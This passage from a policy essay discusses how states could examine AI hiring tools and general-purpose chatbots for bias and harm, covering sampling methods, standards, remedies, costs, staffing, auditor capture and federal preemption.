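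The *standard* comes from employment discrimination law. The ratio of 0.88 passes the four-fifths rule, but the EEOC calls that rule "merely a rule of thumb". With this many applicants, the difference between men and women is far too large to be chance. The employer would therefore have to show that career gaps help predict job performance. If the tool worked just as well without them, the employer would have a less discriminatory alternative. The two sides might well disagree on these questions, but courts have long experience with them.

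The city couldn't use a fixed tolerance like the NAIC's 7% for every tool. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tests a method that flags individual decisions for human review when the evidence of bias passes a threshold. The threshold has to catch harmful decisions without flagging more than reviewers can handle, and one tuned on one set of data worked poorly on another. The paper recommends setting the threshold separately for each deployment.

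The *remedy* is harder than in insurance. An insurer can pay each customer the amount it owed. The employer could reconsider the 2,300 applicants, but it has already filled the jobs, and nobody knows which of the 690 it would have hired. It could invite them to apply for the next openings or pay compensation. The city could also make the employer stop using the tool, but might have no authority over the vendor, whose other customers would still be using it.

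### Examining a general-purpose chatbot

A state examining a chatbot that millions of people use for everything from recipes to medical questions could use the conversation as its unit of review. But the examiner would also have to follow individual users over time, because some harm may build up over months while each conversation might look harmless by itself, as when a lonely user comes to depend on the chatbot. People also tell chatbots things they would never put on a claim form, so the state would need strict rules about who could read the logs, and the company would need to remove names first.

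An ordinary random sample would be nearly useless for finding rare failures. If one conversation in 100,000 contains dangerous medical advice, the NAIC's first sample of 109 has about a 0.1% chance of including one. The examiner would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of finding any.

Sampling by subject solves much of this problem. Suppose a user mentions stopping a prescribed drug in one in 5,000 conversations, and all of the dangerous advice is in those conversations. If software picked them out, a random sample of 100 would contain about five dangerous answers. The examiner would still have to know which subjects to search for, and would not see any conversations the software missed.

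An examiner reviewing a chatbot has no standard for deciding which answers are violations. Suppose a user asks whether she can stop taking her antidepressants over a weekend. The chatbot correctly lists the withdrawal symptoms, tells her that many people manage it, and suggests speaking to a doctor in its last sentence. One examiner might pass this answer because it is accurate and mentions a doctor. Another might fail it because the warning should have come first. Two insurance examiners checking whether a letter was late would get the same result, because both would count the days.

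Existing consumer protection law could apply to a chatbot that falsely claimed to be a licensed doctor, and a court can decide after an injury whether the company was negligent. But neither gives an examiner a list of standards for checking each conversation, like those in the NAIC's Handbook. The examiner could use the company's own published rules, as in Illinois, but the company could then avoid violations by loosening its rules.

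Legislators could write standards for particular uses. If a law required a chatbot to give a crisis line's number whenever a user mentioned suicide, examiners could check compliance almost as easily as they check whether an insurer met a claims deadline. *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that states have already been working on how chatbots interact with children. Hiring and insurance laws already apply when a company uses a chatbot to screen applicants or deny claims. A regulator could therefore examine a chatbot one use at a time, but could not yet say whether the chatbot treats its users properly in general.

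The remedy depends on the standard too. The company could correct the model and, if it had kept the logs, warn users who had similar conversations. Compensation would usually require proof that a user followed the advice and was harmed as a result.

### Cost and skilled staff

Examinations are expensive. Unum's parent company complained of paying over $1 million for one, and a small employer with a leased hiring tool couldn't afford that. But the cost per application depends on whom the regulator examines. A $300,000 examination of a vendor whose tool screens 30 million applications a year costs one cent per application, while the same examination of an employer with 2,000 applicants costs $150 per application. Regulators could examine vendors in depth and check only a few employers to see how they use the results. That would require a law covering vendors, which New York City doesn't have.

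State agencies may also lack the staff to examine AI. In a 2026 survey of 33 states and territories, 75% of the officials in charge of AI named insufficient staffing as one of their biggest challenges, and 56% had no dedicated AI budget, according to StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026). These officials manage the government's own use of AI and don't examine companies, but an examining agency would have to compete with them for staff.

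Insurance departments that are short of specialists hire contractors at the examined company's expense and share experts through the NAIC. Regulators of other industries could do both if a statute let them charge fees. Better organization would also help. The New York City agency that enforces Local Law 144 never consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law, and it didn't use its formal workbook for reviewing audits. Regulators don't need a machine learning expert to check a published summary against a list of legal requirements.

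### Capture

An auditor that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to please that developer. Illinois tries to prevent this by banning financial interests between auditor and developer and payments that depend on the results. But the developer can still hire a different firm the next year. Having the state assign the auditor and charge the developer would be safer. Under a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, the government would license and oversee the auditors, but developers would still hire them.

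Government examiners can also become too close to the industry, because they hope to work for it later or get used to its methods. For years, fair-lending regulators accepted weak searches for alternatives, and few outsiders could object because the examinations were confidential. Publishing the list of tests and each company's results would help, even if the underlying files stayed secret. Dividing the work between states may also help, because a company would have to win over many regulators, and examinations would continue elsewhere if one of them changed its policy.

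### Federal efforts to override state laws

State examinations of AI also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome" and the Commerce Department to list problematic laws. States with laws on that list could lose broadband and other grants.

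An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to act. Levy reported that by June 2026 the administration had given no sign of suing a state over an AI law or withholding money, and state legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before. Congress had not passed a national law, and members of both parties had just harshly criticized a bipartisan House draft.

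The administration's best argument is that a developer offers much the same model everywhere and shouldn't have to satisfy fifty different regulators. Insurance regulators have partly addressed this problem by examining national companies together, though insurers still complain about duplication. Congress could also address it by creating a federal examiner. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating one, companies would be left with voluntary audits like those in the White House accord.

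The McCarran-Ferguson Act gives insurance departments some protection from all this, but laws on hiring tools and chatbots have no equivalent. A state that wanted examinations to survive would do best to base them on consumer protection law, because the White House has said it won't target state laws that protect consumers and children or prevent fraud. There could still be a dispute over whether examining a hiring tool for racial bias counts as protecting consumers.
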